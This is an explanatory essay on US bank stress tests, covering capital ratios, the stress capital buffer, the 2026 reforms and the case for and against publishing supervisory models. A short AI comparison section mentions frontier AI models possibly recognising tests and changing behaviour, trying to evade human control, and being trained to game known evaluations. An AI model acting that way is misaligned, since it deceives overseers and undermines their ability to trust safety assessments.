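# Publishing Bank Stress Test Results, Scenarios and Models, and What It Teaches About Disclosing Frontier AI Assessments

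## How a bank stress test works and what can be published about it

A bank stress test estimates how a bank would fare in a severe recession. In a supervisory stress test, the regulator makes the estimate itself. It projects how much capital each large bank would lose under a scenario, which is a hypothetical path of unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other variables. US regulators ran the first such test in 2009, during the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, now uses the results to decide how much capital each large bank must hold.

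Regulators, banks and economists have argued ever since about how much of the stress test the public should see. A regulator can publish the results and keep its method secret, or publish the method too and accept that banks will study it. US practice has moved toward publication. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Board voted 6-1 on 30 September 2026 to seek public comment every year on its scenarios and supervisory models. The models are the equations that turn a scenario and a bank's data into projected losses and revenue. Companies that build the most capable AI systems face a similar choice about the safety tests they run on their own products.

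### Why banks hold capital

A bank lends mostly other people's money. Suppose a bank has made $100 billion of loans, using $90 billion from depositors and lenders and $10 billion from shareholders. The $10 billion is its capital. If borrowers fail to repay $6 billion, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors lose nothing, but if they fail to repay $12 billion, the capital is gone and the bank can no longer pay everyone it owes. Trouble usually starts well before that point. Lenders and large depositors tend to leave a bank whose capital looks low, and a bank short of capital cuts its lending, which makes a recession worse.

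The most important capital measure here is the CET1 ratio, which is a bank's common equity tier 1 capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. This capital is mainly common shares and retained profits, and it is the bank's best protection against losses. Risk weighting makes riskier assets count for more. Under the standard US rules, a dollar lent to an ordinary company counts as a full dollar, a dollar of sound first mortgage as fifty cents, and a dollar of US government bonds as nothing. Every large US bank must keep a CET1 ratio of at least 4.5 percent (Federal Reserve, 2025) and must hold further capital above that minimum.

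A ratio of this kind describes a bank on one day. A bank can report a comfortable ratio in a good year and still own loans that would all default together in a downturn. A stress test is meant to detect this risk in advance.

### The Federal Reserve's test, step by step

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the crisis, requires the Fed to test bank holding companies with $250 billion or more in assets every year and to publish a summary of the results. A later law requires periodic tests of those with between $100 billion and $250 billion, which the Fed generally tests every other year. The number of banks tested therefore varies from year to year, and the Federal Reserve (2026) counted 22 in 2025 and 32 in 2026. Most of the details below come from the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a proposed rule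 that gives the fullest official account of how the test works.

The Fed first writes two scenarios, a mild baseline and a "severely adverse" one, and uses the severe one to set capital requirements. The severe scenario includes 28 published variables covering the United States and foreign economies. Fed staff choose the path of unemployment first and then fit other measures of economic activity to it, following the pattern of US recessions since the Second World War. In the 2026 severe scenario, which the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized in February, US unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent, and commercial property prices fall by 39 percent. The Fed stresses that this scenario is not a forecast.

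Some of the loan calculations need state or county figures. To get them, the Fed applies the national change to each region's own starting point and does not try to predict which regions would suffer most. If national unemployment rises by half a percentage point in a quarter of the scenario, it rises by half a point in every state. The Fed also derives a few unpublished variables, such as Mexico's economic growth, from the 28 published ones.

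Banks with large trading operations are also tested against a "global market shock", a sudden change in the prices of shares, bonds, currencies and commodities. Banks with substantial trading or custody businesses are also tested against the default of the trading partner whose failure would cost them the most.

The second ingredient is data from the banks, which file detailed information about their loans and securities in monthly, quarterly and annual reports known as the FR Y-14. If a bank's data for a portfolio are still too poor to use after the Fed has asked for corrections, the Fed assigns the portfolio a deliberately high loss rate. This may be, for example, the 90th percentile of the rates the Fed projects for other banks, so a bank has little to gain from reporting badly.

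The Fed then runs the scenario and the data through 21 component supervisory models, which fall into four groups:

- Credit risk: losses on ordinary loans to households and businesses.
- Market risk: losses on trading positions, securities and other assets that banks carry at market value.
- Net revenue: income and running costs, including losses from failed systems, human error and outside events.
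- Aggregation: the sums that combine everything else into profit, capital and capital ratios.

For most types of loan, the calculation in each quarter is a product of three numbers:

*projected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default*

Suppose a bank has $10 billion in car loans. If 2 percent of borrowers default in a quarter, and the bank loses 40 percent of what they owe, the projected loss is 0.02 × 0.40 × $10 billion, or $80 million. The scenario affects both the default rate and the share lost. Higher unemployment makes default more likely, and for a mortgage, lower house prices reduce what the bank recovers by selling the home. For some consumer loans, the Fed instead projects losses directly from the share of loans that banks have written off in the past.

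The Federal Reserve applies the same approach across banks and does not rely on their own projections. This makes the results comparable, but it leaves out some of what is peculiar to each bank. Projected losses vary widely by type of loan. In its *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026), they are 1.5 percent of domestic first mortgages and 17.1 percent of credit card balances over the whole period.

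A bank's result depends on its revenue as well as its losses, so a bank with a high loss rate can still do well. Synchrony, a card lender, had the highest loan loss rate of all 32 banks in 2026, at 20.7 percent. Its CET1 ratio fell only from 12.6 percent to a low of 12.5 percent, because the Fed projected that its revenue after expenses would exceed the money it had to set aside for bad loans by almost $9 billion.

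The calculation covers nine quarters. For each quarter, the Fed subtracts costs and losses from revenue, adjusts for tax and other items, and works out how much capital the bank has left. The Fed assumes the bank keeps its balance sheet the same size throughout. Without that assumption, a bank could "shrink to health", in the Fed's phrase, by refusing new loans when households and businesses most needed them.

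The Fed looks for the lowest CET1 ratio in any of the nine quarters, which can be well below the final ratio. Across all 32 banks in 2026, revenue after expenses ($719 billion) almost exactly matched loan provisions and other losses ($718 billion), and the combined ratio started at 12.8 percent, fell to 11.2 percent and finished at 12.7 percent. It fell and then recovered because revenue builds up over the whole period, while much of the reduction in capital comes early. Banks must set money aside for the next four quarters of expected loan losses, and the losses from the global market shock are all counted in the first quarter. Goldman Sachs's ratio started at 14.3 percent, fell to 11.4 percent and finished at 16.5 percent.

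### From the lowest ratio to a capital requirement

Since 2020 the Fed has turned this result into a requirement by formula. The stress capital buffer is extra capital that a large US bank must hold on top of the 4.5 percent minimum. The Federal Reserve's *Regulations Q, Y, and YY* (2020), the rule that created it, defines it as the fall in the bank's CET1 ratio in the test plus a year of planned dividends:

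*stress capital buffer = (starting CET1 ratio − lowest projected CET1 ratio) + four quarters of planned common stock dividends as a percentage of risk-weighted assets*

If the sum is less than 2.5 percent, the buffer is 2.5 percent. The Fed takes the dividends that the bank plans to pay in the fourth to seventh quarters of the period and divides them by risk-weighted assets in the quarter when the ratio is lowest.

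Suppose a bank's CET1 ratio starts at 12.0 percent and falls to 9.0 percent in the test, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is the 3.0 point fall plus 0.5, or 3.5 percent. Adding the 4.5 percent minimum, the bank must keep a CET1 ratio of 8.0 percent. The largest and most complex banks must also meet a surcharge. If the ratio had fallen only to 11.0 percent, the sum would have been 1.5 percent, and the buffer would have been set at the 2.5 percent floor instead.

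Banks care about the equations in supervisory models because these small percentages apply to very large amounts. If the bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, its 3.5 percent buffer is $17.5 billion, and one basis point, a hundredth of a percentage point, is $50 million. A revision to one supervisory model that moved the bank's low point from 9.0 to 8.8 percent would raise its required capital by $1 billion.

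The buffer depends on how far the ratio falls, whatever level it starts from. Two banks that start at 12 and 15 percent and each lose three points have the same buffer, apart from any difference in planned dividends. A bank therefore cannot reduce its buffer just by raising more capital. It has to plan smaller dividends, or change its business so that the supervisory models project smaller losses or more revenue.

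A bank whose capital ratio drops below its total requirement faces automatic limits on dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses, and the limits tighten as the ratio approaches the minimum. The Fed made an exception for the 2026 results by voting to keep existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with supervisory models that the public had commented on.

### What a regulator can publish

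Four parts of this machinery can be made public separately, and each of them more or less fully.

Results are the most familiar kind of disclosure. A regulator can release one figure for the whole banking sector or results for each named bank. The Fed publishes bank-level results in some detail. In the 2026 test, for example, it reported that First Citizens fell from 11.2 to 6.7 percent and projected losses of 12.5 percent on the bank's domestic commercial property loans.

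The timing of the scenario's release matters as much as its content. Under the long-standing US rules, the Fed had to give banks the scenario by 15 February, and it tested their balance sheets as of the previous 31 December. Banks therefore learned the details of the hypothetical recession too late to change the balance sheets being tested. For the 2026 test, the Fed published a draft scenario in October 2025, before the balance sheet date, and the final version differed little from it.

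Regulators have the most choice in how much to disclose about their supervisory models. A regulator can describe the models in general terms, list the most important variables, or publish the losses the models estimate for hypothetical loan portfolios, which lets a bank compare those estimates with its own. The fullest disclosure is to publish every equation with its coefficients.

The last thing a regulator can publish is the rule that links results to consequences. The stress capital buffer formula is a very explicit example. A regulator could instead decide the consequences at its own discretion, and a bank might then know its result without knowing what would follow.

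These parts are useful to different audiences. A bank already has its own data, so with the scenario, the equations and the formula it can calculate its buffer before the Fed does, and work out how the buffer would change if it sold one set of loans and bought another. An investor with the same documents could not do this, because the banks' FR Y-14 filings are confidential. Bank-level results therefore mainly inform outsiders, while the full equations are most directly useful to the banks, though academics and analysts can check them for mistakes.

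### What was public in the United States, 2009 to 2020

- 2009: In the first test, the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program, regulators published bank-level results for 19 banks. They also published the scenario, which consisted of paths for economic growth, unemployment and house prices, and the capital target that banks had to meet. They described their methods and gave ranges of loss rates, but did not release the equations.
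- 2013: The Fed published bank-level results for 18 banks, and the scenario ahead of the test. It also adopted a policy statement on how it designs scenarios. An appendix to the results described the supervisory models in words. The rule on consequences was public too: as the Federal Reserve later summarized it, a bank had to stay above the minimum ratios under stress after nine quarters of planned dividends and buybacks, and the Fed could object to its capital plan if it did not.
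- 2019: Bank-level results and the scenario remained public. The Federal Reserve (2019) added ranges of estimated loss rates on banks' actual loans, loss rates on hypothetical loan portfolios, and certain equations and key variables. It published the principles behind its supervisory models and a numerical guide to the path of house prices. It held back the complete equations, in order to keep its test independent of the banks.
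- 2020: The stress capital buffer replaced the Fed's power to object on the basis of the numbers, so the link from result to requirement became a published formula. The Fed also began to publish each bank's buffer. The supervisory models remained only partly public.

### The same question in AI

A frontier AI assessment uses tests to judge whether a highly capable AI model (a trained AI system, not a regulator's supervisory model) could cause catastrophic harm. The developer or an outside evaluator might test whether the AI model can help someone without training to make a biological weapon, whether it can break into well-defended computer networks, or whether it tries to evade human control. As with a bank stress test, the results, the test material, the scoring method and the rule for what happens after a bad result can each be public or secret. Governments, customers and independent researchers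 can hardly judge a claim of safety if they know nothing about the tests behind it. But a developer that knows the questions can train its AI model to do well on them, published questions can get into training data by accident, and a detailed test of weapons knowledge may itself be dangerous to publish. An AI model may also be able to tell that it is being tested and change its behavior, whereas a portfolio of mortgages does not behave differently because the Fed is examining it.

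## The case for publishing the models and scenarios too

From 2020, a large US bank could look up the formula for its stress capital buffer, but not the full equations behind the formula's largest component. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for the largest banks, and the American Bankers Association, which represents banks of every size, wanted the Fed to publish everything. Their most senior ally at the Fed was Michelle Bowman, who in June 2025 became vice chair for supervision, the governor in charge of bank oversight. That October, Governors Christopher Waller and Stephen Miran voted with Bowman to propose opening the supervisory models and scenarios to public comment.

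### A binding requirement and its unseen rules

On 24 December 2024 the two associations, the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio groups sued the Fed in a federal court in Ohio. They claimed that the Fed was breaking the Administrative Procedure Act, but did not ask for an end to stress tests. Under that 1946 law, a US agency must generally publish a draft, let anyone comment, and respond to the main objections before adopting a binding rule.

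The Fed had done this for the buffer formula. But the formula's result depends on the scenario and the supervisory models, so revising a model's equations can raise a bank's requirement even if the formula stays the same. The associations argued that the scenarios and equations were therefore also rules and needed public comment. A tax authority would do something similar if it published the tax rate but kept its definition of income secret.

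The act defines a rule broadly, as an agency statement of "general or particular applicability and future effect", and equations that the Fed applies to every large bank fit that wording fairly well. The Fed could have argued that each year's calculation applies an existing rule to one bank's facts, for which the act does not require public comment. But on 23 December 2024, the day before the associations sued, the Fed announced that it would seek comment on its supervisory models and scenarios, and it gave the changing legal landscape as a reason. Six months earlier, the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

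Bowman thought the Fed had moved too late, complaining that the Board acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's regulatory briefing *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. Bowman also treated publication as a matter of due process, because a bank should be able to see and challenge the regulator's reasoning for a requirement it must obey.

Someone who accepts this argument would want the equations published even if secrecy caught a few more weak banks. But the argument depends on the test having binding consequences, which some critics would remove. One is Christopher Appel, a former Fed official who directs banking policy at Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. According to 鲍's report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Appel wants the Fed to stop setting capital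 requirements with the test and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. If no requirement followed automatically from the result, banks would have a much weaker claim to see every equation in advance.

The due process argument can also support going further than the Fed has. In its 2025 proposal, the Federal Reserve asked whether it should write the equations into its regulations. This would give banks the firmest possible guarantee, because the Fed could not change an equation without amending a regulation, but it would also keep the Fed from quickly fixing a faulty one. The final rules rely on annual publication and comment instead.

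### Errors that outsiders find

A bank that disagrees with its preliminary buffer can ask the Fed to reconsider it. Goldman Sachs did so in 2024. The Fed agreed to change how it treated certain past expenses in the bank's data and lowered the buffer from 6.4 to 6.2 percent.

Morgan Stanley won a larger correction in September 2025, when the Fed cut the bank's buffer from 5.1 to 4.3 percent. The dispute involved loans that a bank chooses to carry at market value, and the part of the test in which a bank's most important trading partner defaults. The Federal Reserve (2026) adjusted both parts of its 2026 methodology in line with that decision, so one bank's appeal changed the calculation for other banks too.

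These cases show that the Fed makes mistakes and that outsiders can catch them, as those who favor publication argue. But both banks won their appeals before the Fed had adopted its new publication rules. Each could compare its result with its own records and notice that something was wrong. Full publication is most useful for finding errors that affect every bank in the same way, such as an equation that understates how fast commercial property loans go bad in a recession, because a bank checking only its own result is much less likely to notice them.

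The appeals are also biased, because banks complain when an error makes their buffer too high but have no reason to report one that makes it too low. Corrections that come only from banks will therefore tend to lower requirements over time, even if every one is justified. Publication could offset this if academics, rating agencies and groups such as Better Markets looked for errors that make buffers too low. But they would lack the banks' confidential loan data, so they could criticize an equation's logic more easily than test its coefficients.

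The Fed first sought public comment on a scenario for the 2026 test, and the result is a small sample of what public review produces. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. PwC's *Fed stress test scenarios and SCB freeze* (2026) reports that the final version kept the draft's overall severity and updated its starting values with newer data. In the market shock, the Fed softened some of the assumed changes in commodity prices, including oil, and refined its treatment of certain mortgage-backed securities. The Federal Reserve (2026) said these two revisions were meant to treat similar holdings more consistently and make the shock more plausible.

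Commenting on the supervisory models takes far more work. The October 2025 proposal fills 98 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the model documentation is published separately. The Fed gave the public an extra month to comment, until 21 February 2026 (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). SIFMA (2026), the trade association for securities firms, joined the Chamber of Commerce and other associations in a single letter on the proposal, the data and the documentation. The associations can pay specialists to do this every year, but most other readers cannot, so the Fed may still hear mainly from the banks even though anyone can comment.

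### Planning and lending with less uncertainty

Goldman Sachs's buffer was 6.2 percent from October 2024 and 3.4 percent a year later. Banks have trouble planning around a requirement that can move by nearly three percentage points in a year, even when it moves in their favor. A new business line takes years to build, and the bank has to guess how much capital it will require.

Uncertainty about capital requirements also ties up capital. A bank holds a cushion above its total requirement to avoid the automatic limits on payouts, and it needs a larger cushion if it cannot predict next year's requirement. Suppose a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets holds a cushion of 1 percent, or $5 billion. If publication made the requirement predictable enough for the bank to halve the cushion, it would free $2.5 billion. At a capital ratio of 10 percent, that would support $25 billion of new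 loans to ordinary companies.

The Fed adopted this reasoning in its account of the proposal's benefits. It argued that banks could plan further ahead if they understood how much capital each business line required, and that this could help them lend to households and businesses. In a memo, Federal Reserve staff (2025) said they expected no material change in the overall level of required capital. If they are right, any extra lending has to come from banks planning better and holding less capital above the requirement, not from lower requirements.

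A bank need not lend the capital it frees and can return it to shareholders instead. 鲍 reports that large banks' dividends and buybacks after the 2026 test exceeded their 2019 record. These payouts show that extra capital need not lead to more lending, though they don't measure the effect publication will have, because the new rules were not yet in force.

A second difficulty with the planning argument is that the Fed cannot publish equations that help banks plan without also helping them game the test. A bank considering expanding its credit card business can put the new loans through the equations and see how much its buffer would rise. It can also use them to compare two portfolios that it considers equally risky, and buy the one with the smaller projected loss.

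### What investors would gain

Investors already see each bank's results, but they cannot always tell why a result has changed. A fall in a bank's projected losses may mean that the bank has become safer, or it may only mean that the scenario was milder or that the Fed revised an equation. If the Fed documents every change to its supervisory models before it publishes results, analysts can start to tell these explanations apart.

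Earlier disclosure may also make markets calmer. InvestmentNews' *Fed supervisory shift toward transparency could steady markets and credit outlook* reports that changes in capital rules have caused abrupt market moves in the past as banks adjusted their buybacks and lending. It argues that advance notice of supervisory models and scenarios would help markets prepare.

This is still the weakest of the four arguments for publishing the equations, because investors cannot run them without the banks' confidential data. The equations would only help investors interpret results that are already public.

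### From the 2024 commitment to the 2026 rules

The Fed took 21 months to turn its commitment of December 2024 into final rules. In April 2025 it first proposed averaging each bank's results over two years. The main proposal, which also covered how the Fed designs scenarios, followed on 24 October 2025, along with documentation of the supervisory models and a draft scenario for 2026. Bowman (2025), in *Welcome remarks*, told a research conference that month that the Fed would describe the calculations behind any variable whose path does not follow from a published numerical guide. It would also explain how it chooses the severity of the global market shock and how long it assumes a bank would need to sell or hedge its positions.

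When the Fed froze buffers in February 2026, Bowman defended the wait for public feedback (Bloomberg Government, *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams*, 2026). Governor Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair for supervision, dissented. He called the existing buffers "outdated" and wanted the 2026 test to set new ones (Barr, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, 2026).

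The freeze did not necessarily favor the banks. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that their combined capital fell less in the June 2026 results than in any test since the 2020 reform. Some banks might have received lower buffers if the Fed had applied those results.

Barr also cast the only vote against the final rules on 30 September 2026. The Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and other groups welcomed them in a joint statement. 鲍 reports that the rules largely match the proposals, although *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026) noted that two provisions came from public comments.

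In April 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed averaging that year's stress test results with those of 2024 immediately. The final rules delay averaging until 2028, so that it uses only supervisory models on which the public has had a chance to comment.

The proposal also laid down an annual calendar, which Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), a law firm that advises banks, summarized. With the new balance sheet date, one cycle runs as follows:

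- 30 September: the date of the balance sheets that the Fed will test.
- By 15 October: the Fed publishes draft scenarios and allows at least 30 days for comment.
- By 15 February: the Fed publishes the final scenarios.
- By 15 May: the Fed publishes full documentation of its supervisory models and identifies what has changed. It must also have responded to comments on any material change before using it in a test.
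- June: the Fed publishes the results.

The Fed seeks comment on the scenarios every year, but it seeks comment on a supervisory model again only if it wants to make a material change to that model. The proposal defined a change as a new supervisory model or a conceptual change to an existing one, according to KPMG (2025), an accounting firm. Fitting the same equation to another year of data would probably not count under that definition, even though it alters the coefficients.

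One of the proposal's thresholds for a material change was a move of at least 20 basis points in a projected post-stress CET1 ratio, Sullivan & Cromwell reported. A 15-basis-point change would fall short of this threshold, though at a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets it would equal $750 million of capital. The cutoff lets the Fed make minor fixes without months of consultation, but banks will sometimes face a changed requirement that nobody outside the Fed has commented on.

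The Fed first used the new procedure the day it adopted the rules, when it invited comment on a revised supervisory model for noninterest income, which includes fees and other revenue that does not come from lending. The public had 60 days from publication in the Federal Register to comment.

### What averaging adds

The Fed expects its changes to reduce the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about half. Some simple algebra shows how averaging can do this. Call the fall in a bank's CET1 ratio in this year's test *D₃*, last year's *D₂* and the year before's *D₁*. Without averaging, the part of the buffer that comes from the test changes by *D₃ − D₂* from one year to the next. With averaging, the change is:

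*(D₃ + D₂)/2 − (D₂ + D₁)/2 = (D₃ − D₁)/2*

Averaging a bank's results over two years halves the typical yearly change if the results vary randomly around a steady level. Last year's result is in both this year's average and last year's, so it cancels out, and the average changes by half the difference between this year's result and the one from two years ago. That difference is typically about as large as the difference between results one year apart.

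The drawback of averaging is that buffers respond more slowly to new risk. If a bank takes on lasting risk that adds two points to its projected fall, its buffer rises by one point in the first year and reaches the full two only in the second. A regulator could also get the same steadiness by averaging the results of a secret test, so the banks' complaint about volatility is not in itself a reason to publish equations.

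### The safeguards against gaming

Supporters of publication acknowledge that some banks may try to game a test they know. Randal Quarles, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, conceded in 2018 that there was "some risk" of transactions that reduce losses in the test without reducing real risk, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. The new rules contain three safeguards, which mostly control when the Fed measures a bank and what the bank can know by then.

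Under the old calendar, banks saw the scenario only after 31 December, the date of the balance sheets that the Fed tested. When the Fed began asking for comments in the autumn, banks saw a draft before that date. In the 2026 cycle, they had almost ten weeks to change their balance sheets after the draft appeared. The Fed later froze buffers, so no bank could lower its requirement this way. The new balance sheet date of 30 September comes before the draft is published. A bank that learns in October that the scenario is especially hard on office buildings can still sell its office loans, but too late to improve that year's result.

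Even with the earlier date, a bank can predict part of the scenario before September ends by combining current economic data with the Fed's published guides. These guides show numerically how the Fed sets some scenario variables, and the 2025 proposal added guides for more of them. The date is also the same every year, so a bank could sell risky assets in late September and buy them back in October. This window dressing would require no knowledge of the scenario. The Fed could look for it in the monthly and quarterly data that banks file.

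**An unpredictable date for the trading shock.** A fixed date would offer much less protection for trading positions than it does for loans, because a trading desk can change its positions in an afternoon. The Fed can instead apply the global market shock to a bank's positions on any date in a full year. Under earlier rules, the date had to fall between October and the start of March. Suppose a desk makes its positions look safe only on the last trading day of each quarter, and the Fed picks a date at random from about 250 trading days. The desk then has a 1.6 percent chance of looking safe on the chosen date. To be certain of looking safe, it would have to keep its positions that way all year and give up the profits it hoped to make from the risk.

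This works well against short-lived changes but does nothing about a position that a desk is willing to hold permanently because the market shock implies only a small loss on it.

The Fed runs two different global market shocks each year and counts the one that produces the larger loss, 鲍 reports. Suppose interest rates rise sharply in one shock and fall sharply in the other. A bank that has bet heavily on rising rates gains $3 billion in the first and loses $4 billion in the second, and the Fed counts the $4 billion loss. A bank can therefore no longer do well by betting on the direction of a single shock. To do well, it has to hold positions that survive both, which is closer to being safe.

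Two shocks still cover very little of what markets can do. The 2025 proposal reduced the number of prices and rates in the market shock from more than 20,000 to about 2,300, according to FindKnowDo, but even these can move together in an enormous number of ways. A bank can lose heavily in a combination that neither shock contains. The safeguard also applies only to banks with large trading operations, and ordinary loans are still tested against a single severe recession.

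Under all three safeguards, the equations stay public all year. A bank that finds a type of loan whose risk the supervisory models understate can build up a large portfolio of those loans and hold it through every test date, without seeing the scenario early or reversing anything afterwards. Quarles's answer was to rely on bank examinations, in which supervisors would watch for changes in banks' portfolios and make sure that banks held enough capital for the risks they were taking. An examiner who does this has to judge whether a bank bought an asset for business reasons or to improve its test results, and there is no published equation for that judgment.

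## The case for keeping the supervisory models secret

A regulator can also deal with this problem by keeping the equations secret. A bank cannot easily build up loans whose risk the supervisory models understate if it does not know which loans those are. The Fed took this approach for the first decade of stress testing. Barr still defends it, as did Daniel Tarullo, who oversaw bank regulation at the Fed until 2017. The economist Mark Flannery also made the case for it at a Fed conference, in *Transparency and Model Evolution in Stress Testing* (2019).

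Supporters of keeping the models secret would still disclose other parts of the test. Flannery wants the Fed to keep publishing bank-level results in full detail, and sees little harm in releasing the recession scenario early as long as the models' equations stay confidential. He would not release the global market shock early, because a trading desk could then drop the positions the shock would hit and keep its other risks.

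### The Fed's position in 2019

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models* (2019) accepted much of the case for openness. More detail about the supervisory models would let academics check and improve them, help the public interpret the results, and show banks how buying or selling a portfolio would affect their capital.

The Federal Reserve Board thought that fully disclosing its supervisory models carried serious risks. Banks could change their businesses in ways that improved their results without reducing their risks, and many might crowd into the same favored assets. They might also copy the Fed's models instead of building their own, and so miss risks specific to their own businesses.

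The Board had received twelve comment letters. Some commenters wanted it to publish every equation for comment, while others thought banks should not be able to predict the test perfectly. Some of those who wanted more disclosure suggested making it only to the banks. The Board refused because its practice was not to give banks any information about the test that it did not also give the public.

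### Gaming

Tarullo warned in a 2016 speech that banks that knew the equations would "take risks in areas not well-captured by the stress test" (quoted in Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, 2020).

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of type A loans. The supervisory model correctly projects that they would lose 6 percent of their value in a severe recession. The bank then learns that the model projects a loss of only 3 percent on type B loans, although its own records suggest that the true figure is 8 percent. The bank moves $20 billion from type A to type B.

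| Portfolio | Projected loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion of type A | $6.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
| $80 billion of type A, $20 billion of type B | $5.4 billion | $6.4 billion |

The remaining type A loans account for $4.8 billion of both the projected and the true loss. The type B loans add $0.6 billion to the projected loss but $1.6 billion to the true one. If nothing else changes, the bank's required capital falls by about $600 million while its true loss rises by $400 million. The test, which had projected this bank's loss exactly, now understates it by $1 billion.

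If the equations were secret, the bank would have to guess the projected loss on type B loans. Suppose it thought 3 percent and 13 percent were equally likely. It would then expect the switch to raise its total projected loss to $6.4 billion. It might still want type B loans for their higher interest, but it could no longer count on them to lower its capital requirement.

Secrecy makes gaming harder but does not prevent it. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, cited hedges that some banks bought in the late 2010s to improve their results, while the full equations were still confidential. Banks could also learn about the equations from the published results. Until 2019, as Flannery pointed out, the Fed tested banks against two recessions of different severity. A bank could compare the increase in its own projected losses between the two with the increase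 in the Fed's projections for it.

Secrecy also makes the error harder for outsiders to find. In the example, the real fault is the 3 percent figure for type B loans, which an outside expert might notice if the equation were public. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, objects that nobody can independently check the accuracy of confidential supervisory models, and uses data from the 2008 crisis to argue that inaccurate ones could lead banks to put their resources in the wrong places. This is a good reason to let outsiders examine the equations. But banks have the data to find such an error and a reason to keep quiet about it, so they may well exploit it before anyone else notices.

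### When secrecy makes banks too cautious

Secrecy can also deter a bank from making a good investment, because the bank fears that the regulator will misjudge the investment. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) weighs this harm against the harm from banks gaming the tests. An earlier version (Leitner and Williams, 2020) sets out the theory in detail.

In their theory, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. It knows how much the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, but the regulator has only an imprecise estimate from its supervisory model. The bank always prefers the risky asset, because others would bear part of the damage if it failed. Society is better off with the risky asset only if it would hold enough value in a crisis.

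The bank passes the test if it chooses the safe asset, or if the regulator's estimate for the risky asset is above a pass mark. If it fails, it must switch to the safe asset and also bears a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank buys the risky asset whenever the estimate is high enough to pass. It does so even when it knows that the estimate is wrong and the asset is dangerous, which is how gaming appears in the theory. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to consider its chance of failing. It buys the risky asset only if

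*p × u − (1 − p) × c ≥ 0*

where *p* is the chance of passing, *u* is the bank's gain if it passes, and *c* is the cost of failing. Assets that would hold up better in a crisis are more likely to pass, so secrecy puts the bank off the worst assets first.

But secrecy can also deter the bank from making sound investments. Suppose a sound investment would earn the bank $100 million if it passes the test and cost it $300 million if it fails, and the chance of passing is 70 percent. The expected result is 0.7 × $100 million − 0.3 × $300 million, a loss of $20 million, so the bank declines. If the regulator lowers the pass mark until the chance of passing is 80 percent, the expected result becomes a gain of $20 million and the bank invests.

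Leitner and Williams find that secrecy is always better than full disclosure if the regulator can set the pass mark freely. The regulator can then stop banks from gaming the test by keeping its estimate secret, and stop them from being too cautious by making the test easier.

Full disclosure becomes better than secrecy if the regulator must apply the same pass mark to banks that differ enough in how much failing the test would hurt them. Banks that would suffer badly are too cautious, while those that would hardly suffer are reckless. A pass mark low enough to encourage the cautious banks would let the reckless ones take too much risk.

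A regulator could also reveal part of what it knows by promising to announce every asset for which its estimate is exceptionally favorable and saying nothing about the rest. Banks would take silence as a bad sign and become more careful about unannounced assets. But they would buy the announced assets freely, including any they knew to be dangerous.

This kind of partial disclosure can be best when banks have a large appetite for risk or lose little by failing. The regulator would need a very hard test to restrain such banks by secrecy alone, and that test would also block many good investments. With partial disclosure, it can set a somewhat easier test and rely on what it keeps secret to discourage some of the risk-taking. When banks lose a lot by failing, an easy test and complete secrecy are better, according to the theory.

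If the regulator cannot adjust the pass mark and secrecy is making banks too timid, however, it should announce some of the assets that would fail, so that banks feel safer buying the others.

It is uncertain how well this theory fits the Fed's test. Large US banks no longer simply pass or fail, because the stress capital buffer rises gradually with the projected loss. The Fed applies one formula to every bank, as in the case where disclosure may be better than secrecy. But that conclusion depends on how much the harm from a bad result varies between banks, which cannot be derived from the theory. The theory also leaves out the possibility that outsiders would correct the supervisory model once they saw it.

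Flannery doubted that secrecy cost banks much. No bank failed the numerical part of the Fed's test between 2014 and 2018, and only six of 35 banks had to reduce their planned payouts in 2018, and two of 18 in 2019. Banks may have held extra capital to be safe, or they may have become good at predicting their results. Flannery also noted that the 100 largest banks held capital ratios averaging 75 percent above their minimums in the late 1990s, long before stress tests, so secrecy cannot be the only reason for large cushions.

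He also cited research on small business lending which found that smaller banks replaced the lending that stress-tested banks cut. If so, uncertainty about the test may hurt large banks more than it hurts borrowers. But all this evidence predates the stress capital buffer. Since 2020, a formula has tied a bank's capital requirement to its test result, so a surprising result changes the requirement directly. The swing of nearly three percentage points in Goldman Sachs's buffer suggests that uncertainty has become a bigger problem than Flannery found in 2019.

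### Model monoculture

Even if no bank tried to game the test, publication could make banks' judgments more alike. Flannery argued that a sensible bank that knows the Fed's estimate of a loan's risk will give some weight to both that estimate and its own. If ten banks rely only on their own estimates, some estimates will be too high and others too low. But if each bank gives half its weight to a Fed estimate that is two percentage points too low, the Fed's error lowers all ten estimates by one point.

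If the Fed published its models, banks could hold the same assets and suffer losses together. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicted that banks would concentrate on assets that the models treat leniently. He also expected them to spend less on managing their own risks, because they could focus on the Fed's equations and the limited range of conditions in its scenarios.

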